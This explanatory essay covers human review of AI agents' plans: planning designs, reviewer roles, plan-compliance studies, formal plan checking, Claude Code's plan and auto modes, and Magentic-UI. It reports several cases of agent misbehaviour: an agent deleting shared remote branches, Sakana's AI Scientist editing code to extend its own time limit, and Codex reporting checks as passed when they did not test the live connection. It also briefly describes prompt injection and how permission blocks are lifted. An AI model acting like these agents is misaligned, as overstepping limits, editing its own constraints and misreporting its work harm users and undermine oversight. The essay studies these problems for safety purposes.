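# Checking an AI agent's plan before it acts: human review and the absent designer

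## Agents, plans and the people around them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. Unlike a chatbot that only recommends flights, an agent with the right access can book one. Before it does, it has to settle on a plan, a stated sequence of steps towards the goal. The people who built the agent almost never see that plan. If anyone checks it before the agent acts, it is the user who asked for the work, someone at the organisation that set up the agent, or a second program standing in for a person.

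### From goal to result

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent as a language model plus "scaffolding", the outside resources that let the model do more than produce text, such as a search engine, a company's private data or a user's login for a payment. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, describes how such a system handles a task. The user states a goal, which the model interprets and turns into a plan. An "action layer" then carries out the steps in an environment of files, code and external services. The system produces an output and a trace, the record of steps, actions and explanations that the agent shows its reviewer.

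An action is one concrete operation with its parameters, and it is easy to confuse with a step of the plan. If the goal is to tidy a project folder, "delete the duplicate files" is a step, while deleting one named file is an action. Someone who agrees to the step has not yet seen which files the agent will treat as duplicates.

A driver who follows a navigation app delegates route-finding, which is a well-defined job. Passi and Singh argue that the user of an agent also delegates discretion, meaning the judgement about which procedure to follow. The plan is worth reading because it is the first place where that judgement becomes visible. The judgement can also show later, because the agent may depart from the plan. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the distance between what the user asked for, what the agent planned and what it did.

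Some agents never write a full plan. The most common design, ReAct (short for "reason and act"), decides one step at a time. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) sets the loop out formally. At each turn the model receives a description of the setting and the task, together with the trace so far,

$$h_t = \langle r_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, r_t, a_t, o_t \rangle,$$

where $r$ is a "thought" (a passage of reasoning in words), $a$ an action and $o$ an observation, such as the contents of a web page. The model generates the next thought $r_{t+1}$ and the next action $a_{t+1}$. The system executes the action, which yields $o_{t+1}$, and the loop starts again with a longer trace. At no point does the design require the model to commit to anything beyond the next action.

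The alternative is plan-and-execute, in which the model first divides the task into subtasks and an executor then works through them, often running a small ReAct loop inside each one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the two approaches. Deciding step by step suits exploratory work, where each result determines what to do next, but it is short-sighted, can get stuck in loops, and uses more compute because the model rereads the whole history at every turn. Planning first uses less compute and suits well-defined tasks with known tools, but it is brittle, because if an early step fails, the rest of the plan may no longer make sense.

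A reviewer can approve only the next action of a pure ReAct agent, because it has no complete plan. A plan-and-execute agent has one, but how much a reviewer can learn from it depends on the executor. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), the executor can be a plain program that calls a predefined function for each step, or a full agent that receives a single high-level objective and works out the rest itself. The plan is close to a list of the actions in the first case but leaves most of them open in the second.

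Plans that look like the same numbered list on a screen can also differ in how long they last and in whether the software enforces them. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes a "predefined" plan, which stays fixed, from a "sequential" one, which the agent updates after each step based on what it has observed. The paper also describes a set-up in which the executor receives the plan only as text, and nothing in the software makes it follow the steps.

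### Designer, deployer, user, reviewer

People deal with an agent in four roles. The designer built it, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to work and sets its permissions. The user gives it a goal, and the reviewer checks a plan, an action or a finished run.

"Designer" is the hardest of the four terms to define, because an agent usually has at least two layers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act treats the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer as separate parties. AutoGPT, an early agent, shows why the separation is useful. It originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but according to *Governing AI Agents*, AutoGPT's own developers had it ask for the user's consent before certain actions and intended to relax that requirement over time. Questions about when an agent stops and asks should therefore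 go first to the product's maker, while the model's developer is the one to ask about what the model tends to do.

Claude Code is a coding agent that reads and changes software projects. Anthropic is both the model's developer and the product's designer. A freelance programmer who installs it chooses its permissions, gives it a task and answers its requests for approval, and so is deployer, user and reviewer at once. Inside a company, the same product can involve four parties: Anthropic as designer, an administrator who switches off certain modes for the whole organisation as deployer, an engineer who gives the agent a task as user, and a colleague who reads the finished change before it goes live as reviewer. A programmer who writes a small agent around someone else's model and runs it on a private laptop holds all four roles.

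The roles around shopping agents vary in a similar way. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, pay for things online. The agent finds the goods and the user confirms the purchase, the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. The user is therefore also the reviewer, and OpenAI is the designer in both senses. An office that buys its furniture through an agent could divide the roles among more people, with a software firm building the agent on another company's model, the purchasing department setting a budget, an employee asking for six chairs, and a finance manager approving the order.

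The shop may also set its own conditions for purchases by agents. Walmart announced in October 2026 that customers would get a separate profile for each agent, according to the Polish outlet Medianews in *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. By default the customer approves every purchase, but the customer can instead let the agent spend up to a limit, such as 50, 100 or 200 dollars. Walmart reserves the right to ask for further approval even below that limit. A company that neither built the agent nor gave it a goal can therefore still decide when a person must approve a purchase.

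*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) focuses on the case where the user is also the reviewer, as is usual in consumer products. This person wants the task finished, but also has to judge whether each step is accurate and safe and foresee its possible consequences.

### Four moments of review

Passi and Singh identify four points at which a person can step in: before delegating the task, at the plan, during execution, and at the output.

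Before delegation there is no plan to judge, so the person sets limits instead. These might be the folders a coding agent may open, the outside services it may reach, and how much computing time it may use, or a price for a shopping agent. Jagran's *AI शॉपिंग एजेंट्स की एंट्री* describes an auto-buy feature in Amazon's shopping assistant that works this way. The user names a target price or discount, and the assistant orders the product when the price falls that far. The instruction stays active for six months, so the assistant may buy the product long after the user's only decision about it.

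The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, formalises this arrangement under the name "Human Not Present". The user approves a set of constraints and leaves. The agent later assembles a checkout and signs it with its own cryptographic key, and the merchant's software verifies that the checkout meets the constraints. AP2 recommends that the authorisation expire as soon as the task allows. It also requires the user's consent screen to run on deterministic code, not a language model, because it treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

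The second moment is plan review, when a person can approve, edit or reject the whole plan before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a proposal. In most sessions the software blocks edits to the source code until the user approves. The user can accept the plan, edit it in a text editor, or send the agent back to keep planning.

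During execution, the person can watch the agent work, or the agent can stop and ask. When it stops before a single action so that a person can allow or refuse it, this is called action approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. ChatGPT Wallet asks before payment, showing the user the merchant, items, total and card, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI plans to let users set rules for spending limits, product categories and time periods, so that they would make part of that decision when they delegate the task. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, divides the checkout into three tools, as The Paypers reported in *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP*. The first inspects the checkout, the second changes details such as the address, and the third places the order but runs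 only after the buyer authorises it.

The fourth moment comes after the agent has acted, when the user can check the result. In one Claude Code mode, the agent edits project files freely and the user reads the changes afterwards. OpenAI advises customers who buy through ChatGPT Wallet to look for the retailer's own confirmation, because a payment can be approved even when no order exists.

A plan shows the reviewer the whole task, but before many of the details exist. An action request contains the details, such as the exact command or sum, but usually little of the whole task. Requests can also arrive in large numbers, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they allow. A trace covers what the agent has already done, so a reviewer who reads it during the run can prevent only the next action, and one who reads it afterwards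 can only repair the damage or, where still possible, undo it.

One session can combine these checks or automate some of them. After approving a plan in Claude Code, the user can either approve each edit individually or switch to auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic designed it to block actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to result from hostile text that the agent has read. The classifier is an automated checker, a program or model that allows or blocks actions instead of a person. In recent versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code start in auto mode by default, so users who don't change the setting see no routine requests for approval.

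### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI often use the phrase "human in the loop" for all of these arrangements. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three traditions: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback that developers use for training. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) uses it for a person who can review and steer an agent's actions throughout execution. This definition covers both someone whose approval the agent needs and someone who happens to be watching.

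In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish more sharply between a person in the loop and a person on the loop, based on the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but they can prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux compare being in the loop to a gate and being on the loop to a switch.

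A practical way to test a review process is to check what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Baum and Laux take an example from an older scale of automation levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves it. At level 6, it goes ahead unless a human vetoes it within a limited time. Level 6 is only one step higher in machine authority, but it allows the system to act while the reviewer is away, which level 5 does not.

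Under this definition, a person whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop even if signing has become routine and they don't read what they sign, because the term refers only to their place in the chain of causes.

Plan review and action approval both put the reviewer in the loop. People on the loop differ in when they act. A supervisor may watch live and intervene. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes this arrangement in Salesforce's customer-service software, where supervisors follow the agents' conversations live and can transfer a chat to a human colleague. The reviewer there works for the deployer, while the user is a customer who may not know that anyone is watching. A person may also read logs afterwards and correct how the agent behaves next time, or set boundaries before the agent starts. Baum and Laux count such boundaries as human involvement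 only if the person can revise them after seeing how the system behaves; otherwise they are part of the design.

The same person can hold several positions at once, because the definitions apply to each decision, not to the whole machine. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for the first decision, on the loop for the second, and can at most adjust the settings for the third in advance. A programmer who approves a coding agent's plan and then switches to auto mode is in the loop for the plan and, at best, on the loop for the edits.

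These definitions don't settle whether a check catches a bad plan, and the relevant evidence is of several kinds. Arguments about how agents work concern what a designer could know in advance. Tests on agents measure whether they follow their stated plans. In experiments, researchers give human reviewers faulty plans and actions and count how many they stop. Records of daily use show what people approve when no researcher has planted an error. Fieldwork and incident reports describe a few cases in more depth. Legal texts and official guidance are evidence about who has a duty to review plans.

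## Why a designer cannot check each plan in advance

A designer cannot check an agent's plans before release because the agent doesn't have any yet. It forms a plan only after a user has given it a goal and it has begun to look at a particular set of files, web pages or accounts. The designer could try to review every plan the agent might ever form, but there are too many. The designer could instead review each plan live, between planning and execution, but it doesn't know what the user wants, the plan changes once the work starts, the run may take place where the designer can't see it, and reading a million plans takes a great many people. Some of these obstacles would remain even for a designer with unlimited money and access, while others depend on how companies happen to sell and host agents.

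### No goal, no plan

Companies turn to agents for tasks whose steps nobody can write down beforehand. Anthropic advises developers, as Willison quotes it in *Building effective agents*, to use agents for open-ended problems where they can't predict the number of steps or hardcode a fixed path. For everything else it recommends the simplest system that works. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for companies, likewise describes processes "where the path forward isn't predetermined". If a designer could write out the plan before release, the customer would hardly need an agent, because an ordinary program would do.

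Designers do sometimes write a very general plan in advance. SWE-agent, a research system that repairs software bugs, has one in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any task. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan's four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and run tests to validate the change. The plan reflects sound practice and the designer can check it in advance, but it doesn't specify a file, command or bug. "Change the code" could mean correcting one line or removing the whole feature that contained the bug, and which of these the agent attempts depends on a bug report that the designer has never seen.

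### Counting the possible plans

Suppose an agent has 20 tools and its plans run to 10 steps. At each step it can call any of the tools, so the number of possible sequences is

$$20^{10} \approx 1.02 \times 10^{13}.$$

A person who read one sequence per second without sleeping would need about 325,000 years to read them all. This counts only the names of the tools. If each tool accepted ten parameter values, such as ten file names, the number of sequences would rise to $200^{10}$, or about $10^{23}$.

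These numbers overstate how hard it is to check plans in advance. Most of the sequences are nonsense, and a computer that checked a million per second would get through the smaller set in about four months. More importantly, a designer can rule out plans without listing them. If an agent has no means of deleting a file, none of the ten trillion sequences can delete one, and the designer can establish this without reading any of them. The count is therefore a good argument against inspecting plans one by one, but not against checking a property that all of them share.

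### A request to clean up old branches

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts several examples from the company's internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". In the version-control system Git, a branch is a separate line of work on a software project. It can be local, on the programmer's own computer, or remote, on a server that colleagues often share. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the local ones.

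The request didn't specify where the branches were, how long a branch must go untouched to count as old, or whether "clean up" meant deleting or something milder. The agent settled all of this when it turned the goal into a plan, which is the first half of the goal-plan-execution gap. The second half is between the plan and the command. A reviewer might well approve the step "Delete the old remote branches", but the command deletes the branches that match its pattern, and a pattern that matches an abandoned experiment can also match a colleague's unfinished work.

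Anthropic designed both the model and the product. The day before, it could have known that programmers ask for tidying up in vague terms and that deleting things from a shared server is destructive, but not what this user meant by "old". Another user with the same project might have typed the same words and wanted exactly what the agent did. The same plan would then be right for one user and wrong for the other. Nobody could tell which by reading the plan, so even an Anthropic engineer watching live would have had to ask the user what "old" meant.

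If most people who ask for this mean their local branches, the designer can make that the default reading and prevent many accidents. But the default is a guess based on users in general, and the designer still hasn't checked what a particular user wants.

Users could also close the gap themselves by specifying every important detail, but Passi and Singh point out that this defeats the purpose of delegating the task. They also note that an agent given minimal guidance has too much discretion and may misread the goal or ignore a constraint.

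### Plans that change on the way

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and do more than the user would approve, as in the branch case. It may misjudge how far an action reaches, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Hostile instructions in a file or web page may hijack it, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that it was not seeing this last problem in practice when it wrote the post.

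Reviewing the plan would catch some of these problems more reliably than others. Overeagerness can show in a detailed plan. A plan based on an honest mistake can look sensible, because the error is in a belief about the world. With prompt injection, the agent typically encounters the hostile text only during execution, when it opens the file or page, so someone reviewing the plan beforehand would have had no chance to see it.

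Agents also depart from their plans without any attacker. Liu and colleagues measured this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four language models and eight versions of the plan. They assigned each action to a phase and scored each run in three ways: the share of the planned phases that occurred at all (PPC), the share that first occurred in the right order (POC), and a score that falls when the agent adds phases from outside the plan (PPF). Overall compliance is their geometric mean,

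$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}.$$

An agent that starts on the test before looking at the code, but does everything else in order, gets 3/4 for order. An agent that only looks at the code and changes it gets 1/2 for phases. Under the standard plan, the small coding model Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added its own steps, while GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance of the four models. Liu and colleagues call such a plan "only advisory", since nothing in the software enforces it. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations. All four models are smaller or older than those behind the leading coding agents of late 2026, so the exact scores may not carry over.

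In that study the plan came from the designer. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested plans that the agent had written for itself and then received back as text. On three of four benchmarks, only 12% to 45% of runs completed the declared steps in order, depending on the model. (The abstract gives 22% to 45%, but the paper's table includes lower figures.) On the fourth, a set of website tasks, 42% to 68% did. Agents followed longer plans less often. In simulated household tasks, the three models followed plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, and plans of six or seven steps in 5% to 21%. The measure is rough, though. When two people judged a sample of the household runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the automatic scoring agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

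An agent's plan often doesn't have to change, because software can hold the agent to it. In the same paper's tests of such software on the household tasks, all three models succeeded less often with a frozen plan than with one they could revise after each step (0.56 against 0.63 for DeepSeek-V4). On software repair, two of the three did better with the frozen plan. A designer can therefore prevent a good deal of drift, but the effect on the success rate varies with the task. The designer also can't stop a colleague from adding a branch, a shop from selling out or a web page from containing an attack while the agent is at work.

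### Access and staff

Live review also requires the designer to see the run, and often it can't. Anyone with the hardware can run an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines, and DeepSeek then receives neither the goal nor the plan. A law firm or a hospital may keep its agent on private servers because its files are confidential. If a customer has installed the software behind a firewall, the product's maker may be as unable to see the run as the model's developer.

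Whether the designer can see a run depends on the deployment. In Claude Code's auto mode, software on Anthropic's side scans what the agent reads, though this is not the same as an employee reading plans. A deployer could also give the designer access by contract.

The cost of live review is easy to estimate if one is willing to invent the inputs. Take a million plans a day and two minutes for each, purely as an illustration. That makes two million minutes, or about 33,300 hours, and at eight hours a day the designer needs

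$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 2}{60 \times 8} \approx 4{,}170$$

reviewers. They get no breaks or weekends, and they see each plan once. If every agent revises its plan once during the run and someone has to read the new version, the number doubles. If the reviewers look only at the riskiest 1%, it falls to about 42. A large company could pay for 42 people and perhaps even for 4,170, though its users would also have to wait for them. The calculation is a strong reason not to read every plan, and a much weaker one not to read any.

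### What a designer can validate

A designer who can't check an agent's plans can still check the conditions under which the agent will carry them out. Tool permissions are the clearest case, because a restriction applies to every plan. Anthropic lets Claude Code freely use a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. But how well a restriction works depends on how well the designer knows what each tool can do. An agent with no "delete" tool can still delete files if it can run arbitrary commands in a shell. For this reason, Claude Code's auto mode suspends the user's standing permissions for shells and script interpreters when it starts. Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete.

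Defaults determine what happens when the user has expressed no view. By default, auto mode trusts only the project the user is working in and treats other servers and storage as external until the user adds them. Its standard settings include more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs or pushing changes straight into a project's main version. The designer doesn't need to know what a particular user means by "clean up old branches" to decide that such a vague request doesn't authorise an irreversible deletion.

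Stopping rules limit how long an agent can continue in the wrong direction. In auto mode, an agent may look for a safer route after an action is refused. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is available, the software ends the process.

A stopping rule works only if the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh recount an example from the company Sakana AI's tests of its AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Auto mode's standard rules prohibit an agent from changing its own permission settings.

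Sakana's team noticed the problem because they ran the system and watched it, which is the only option left to a designer who cannot check each plan in advance. Test runs give evidence about the agent's behaviour as a whole, including combinations of steps that nobody thought to prohibit, and the amount of evidence depends on the number of runs.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Suppose every run fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs in a row all go well is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has just seen $n$ clean runs can work out how large $p$ could be before such a record became unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The limit is where

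$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty test series of that length would have no failures.

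A failure rate of 0.1% is high for an agent that many people use. At the hypothetical volume of a million plans a day, it allows up to 1,000 failures every day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 tests aren't enough to establish that. To lower the bound to one failure in a million runs, the designer needs three million runs without a failure, and strictly speaking, each new version of the model requires a new series of tests.

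The derivation also assumes that the tests contain the same mix of tasks, users and environments as real use. Suppose 1% of real runs involve a situation that the tests never included. The bound does not cover those runs, and if they all fail, the million runs will contain about 11,000 failures instead of 1,000.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's behaviour in tests does not fully carry over to new tasks. When Liu and colleagues repeated their measurements on a second set of software bugs, which were harder and less likely to have been in the models' training data, compliance with the plan was 13% lower on average. Both sets consisted of real bug reports, and the agents ran on the same system, so the difference between test tasks and public use is probably larger. Anthropic tested auto mode's automated checker on 10,000 actions from the real work of its own employees, who presumably know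 the tool better than most customers do. Passi and Singh observed a related concern in a computational biology laboratory that was writing test tasks for agents. If an agent passes the tests only with one scientist's carefully worded instructions, the results may be a poor guide to how it will do when other scientists ask in their own words.

The passes in a clean run must also be correct. In the same laboratory, an agent had to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to compute averages for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. The result happened to fall within the permitted tolerance, so the test counted it as a pass. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. A series of 3,000 passes may contain several such errors, and the rule of three then bounds only the rate of failures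 that the test detects.

### Plans that software can prove correct

Testing samples behaviour, so it can never cover everything. Computer scientists who work on automated planning have long had a better method for their problems, in which a program uses a formal model of the domain to prove that a plan works before anyone executes it. This method is the most serious objection to the argument so far.

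Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain the standard language for such models, the Planning Domain Definition Language or PDDL. One file defines the kinds of objects, their possible relations and the available actions. Another lists the actual objects, the initial state and the goal. In the basic version, a state $s$ is a set of facts, and each action $a$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$, facts it adds and facts it removes. The action is possible only if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the new state

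$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

Suppose a truck and a package are in Paris and the package has to get to London. The plan is to load the package, drive and unload. Driving requires that the truck is in Paris and that the cities are connected; it removes the fact "truck in Paris" and adds "truck in London". A checker goes through the plan step by step, testing each action's requirements and updating the facts. It accepts the plan if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal. If the plan leaves out loading, the check fails at unloading. The checker has to consider only this plan, not the trillions of others, and its work grows with the number of steps.

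*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining language models with checkers of this kind. A model proposes a plan, which a set of "critics" then examines. Hard critics test correctness, and the paper suggests using VAL, a program that validates PDDL plans, for this. Soft critics judge style and preference, and a language model may serve as one. A controller collects the objections and sends them back to the model, which tries again until the plan passes every hard critic. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the model solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, and 70% in a logistics domain. In a version of Blocks World with misleading names, it solved only about 10% because it rarely proposed anything usable, though any plan the system output had still passed the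 check.

The title of that paper is now out of date. The paper reported that GPT-4 on its own produced correct plans about 12% of the time. Corrêa and colleagues gave newer models 360 fresh tasks, some of which needed more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and failed on 115, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Better language models make fewer errors, but unlike conventional planners they still don't guarantee a valid plan, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through the checker VAL and discarded the invalid ones.

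Where this approach works, it answers much of the case against checking. The designer or a domain expert helps build the model once. A program then checks each plan when it arises and again whenever the agent revises it, with little effort and, if necessary, on the customer's own machines. The designer still hasn't seen the plan, but it has made sure that no plan goes ahead unchecked. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the repeated cycle of proposal and criticism because they think taking part would require an infeasible amount of human time. People contribute once per domain, to get the model right, and once per problem, when the user helps complete the specification.

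The proof is only as reliable as the model of the domain. If the model includes a road that has since closed, a plan that sends a truck down that road can still pass the check. Good models exist where people have had reason to build them and the environment is limited, as in logistics, lift control and manufacturing. A simulator can replace a formal model, but it provides a prediction rather than a proof. In December 2025, the Mars rover Perseverance made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), engineers first ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables.

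Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one narrow passage, they had photographs from the ground that Claude hadn't seen, which showed the sand ripples more clearly. The team of specialists was also supporting only two drives, far fewer than a million plans a day.

No such model exists for much of what people ask agents to do. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes it as infeasible to write sound checkers for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into rules. Writing a good essay is a typical example. The paper also warns that a person in the loop may not help much if they don't know the answer or can't verify it. Many tasks combine requirements that are easy to check with others that are harder. When planning a holiday,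 a program can check that the total cost stays within the budget, but it is harder to check that the destination is "somewhere quiet".

The branch deletion is a mixed case too. Git follows exact rules, so someone could write a model in which a branch must exist before it can be deleted and is gone afterward. A checker would then confirm that the agent's plan deletes every branch that matches the pattern. The proof would be correct, but the user might still lose the work. The checker would help if the model also recorded who owns each branch and a rule prohibited deleting other people's branches. But someone would have to think of that rule beforehand, and the user would still have to say what "old" means.

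### Principle, cost and access

A designer cannot read a plan in advance, whatever the budget, because the plan doesn't exist until there is a goal. The designer also can't be sure what the user wants, because even in principle the request and the state of the computer together don't determine it. More information about the user would improve the designer's guess, and asking the user would settle the matter, but then the user would be doing part of the checking.

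There are too many possible plans for a designer to list, but the designer can still set permissions that cover all plans, and a checker can examine the one at hand. Plans can also change during execution. Some changes are unavoidable because the world keeps changing while the agent works, but others depend on how the system is designed, because software can hold an agent to its plan.

The limits on a designer's access and staff time can change. Contracts and hosting arrangements determine whether a designer can see a run, and reviewing takes less staff time when a program can safely clear some of the plans. But even if Anthropic had had unlimited staff and a view of every session, an engineer reviewing the branch deletion before the command ran would still have had to ask the user which branches to delete.

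## How a plan review step works and what an approved plan guarantees

In the branch deletion, only the user knew which branches were old enough to delete. A plan review step puts the plan in front of that person before the agent acts. A complete version of it is a loop:

1. The agent receives a goal, looks around without changing anything, and drafts a plan.
2. The software shows the plan to the reviewer, who is usually the user.
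3. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects it. After a rejection, the agent stops or returns to step 1 with the reviewer's comments.
4. The software lets the agent carry out the approved version and nothing else.
5. If the agent can't continue without a material departure from that version, it stops, drafts a new one and returns to step 2.
6. When the work ends, the agent reports what it did and where that differed from the plan.

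### What each step adds

An agent that drafts a plan inside the user's project can see both the goal and the project, which a designer can't. It can list the branches, check when someone last changed each one, and write seven names into the plan instead of the word "old". Its findings may still be wrong, for example because its copy of the branch list is weeks out of date.

Showing the plan to the user removes the problems of access and staffing, because each user reads their own plans. But the user sees only what the agent wrote down, which may not include the pattern that selects the branches.

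The user's decision on a plan reveals what they meant, which a designer can't learn on any budget. It doesn't prove that the user read the plan carefully or understood it, and experiments are needed to measure how many faulty plans people stop.

When software holds the agent to the approved version of the plan, the approval limits what the agent can do afterwards. If the plan names seven branches to delete, the software can refuse to delete an eighth. It can't check whether deleting the seven was wise, and it can be only as strict as the plan is specific, since almost any action fits a step such as "tidy up the repository".

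Asking again lets the user consider facts that didn't exist when they approved the plan. For example, a colleague might have added work to one of the seven branches this morning. It is hard to define a material departure from the plan. Counting every small difference turns plan review into action approval, while letting the agent decide makes the check depend on the judgement of the system under review. A sensible compromise is to fix some triggers beforehand, such as a target that the plan doesn't name, a new recipient, a higher price, or any irreversible step.

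The report is often the user's first chance to notice a fault in the execution, but the agent usually writes it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to improve a data pipeline and then check that a connection to an outside service worked. Codex reported that all four checks had passed, but they could pass with a stored response, so they didn't show that the live connection worked.

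### Plan mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's plan mode covers the first three steps of the loop well. Planning can still cause harm, because exploring the project can include running shell commands. According to Anthropic, the auto-mode classifier reviews these commands by default where auto mode is available, and otherwise the software asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set. Neither these checks nor the block on edits during planning applies in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions.

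When the user approves the plan, the same choice also sets how closely they will supervise the work, either in auto mode or by reviewing each edit. If the user started the session with permission checks bypassed, approving the plan can mean there will be no further prompts.

Approval ends plan mode, and the new permission mode determines which actions need another check. In auto mode, Claude Code automatically approves edits to files in the working directory, except in some protected locations. Anthropic's published order of checks does not include a check for whether the plan mentioned the file. The classifier's rules are based on the kind of action, such as overwriting a shared branch's history or deleting files that existed before the session. An edit outside the approved plan can therefore go ahead if that kind of edit is permitted. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working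 without stopping to ask clarifying questions, which makes step 5 less likely.

Users can add limits in their own words. If someone writes "don't push" (don't send changes to the server), the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes a condition for lifting it has been met. The classifier rereads the instruction in the conversation each time instead of relying on a stored rule, so the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting that blocks the action in every mode. The same caution presumably applies to a condition that a user types into a plan.

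To override a block, the user has to name the detail that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch in a force-push (overwriting the history on the server). Telling the agent "you can force-push" does not lift the block. Once given, the permission covers one action unless the user has said otherwise. Plan approval has no comparable test of how specific the plan's steps are.

### Magentic-UI

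*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that implements more of the loop. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, talks to the user and directs other agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks a question. It then lists the steps, giving each a title, details and the agent responsible. For a request to collect recent papers on computer use, a browsing agent searches for the papers in the first step, and a coding agent puts their details into a table in the second.

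The user can edit the steps directly or describe a change in a message, and nothing starts until they accept the plan. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it can correct the plan in a few seconds. The request was clear, but the agent lacked the user's knowledge of where to shop.

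Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language for the plan because people can read and edit it easily. A Python program could express more complicated procedures, but fewer users would understand it. The choice also affects enforcement, since a computer can run code exactly as written, while a model has to interpret a sentence.

During execution, the software tracks the current step. In each round, the Orchestrator judges whether the step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan no longer works, the system returns to planning and needs the user's approval for the new version. Magentic-UI therefore has an explicit version of step 5, which Claude Code's plan mode leaves to the agent and the chosen permission mode. But a language model decides when the plan has stopped working, so the user isn't asked about a departure that the Orchestrator misses.

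A separate component, the action guard, covers actions that may be irreversible. The developers assign each type of action to one of three classes in advance. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks the user first. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the system goes ahead without asking. Clicking a button may be irreversible, because it can open the next page or submit an order, so a language model judges at the time of the action whether the user needs to approve it.

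The guard matters because the plans are short. In three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran, the median plan had two steps. A user who approves "find the product" and "buy it" knows little about the individual clicks. Microsoft's more recent product page, *Magentic-UI*, describes a version that runs smaller models on the user's device and still requires approval before irreversible actions. According to Microsoft, users can also set how often the system needs their approval.

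### A test with simulated users

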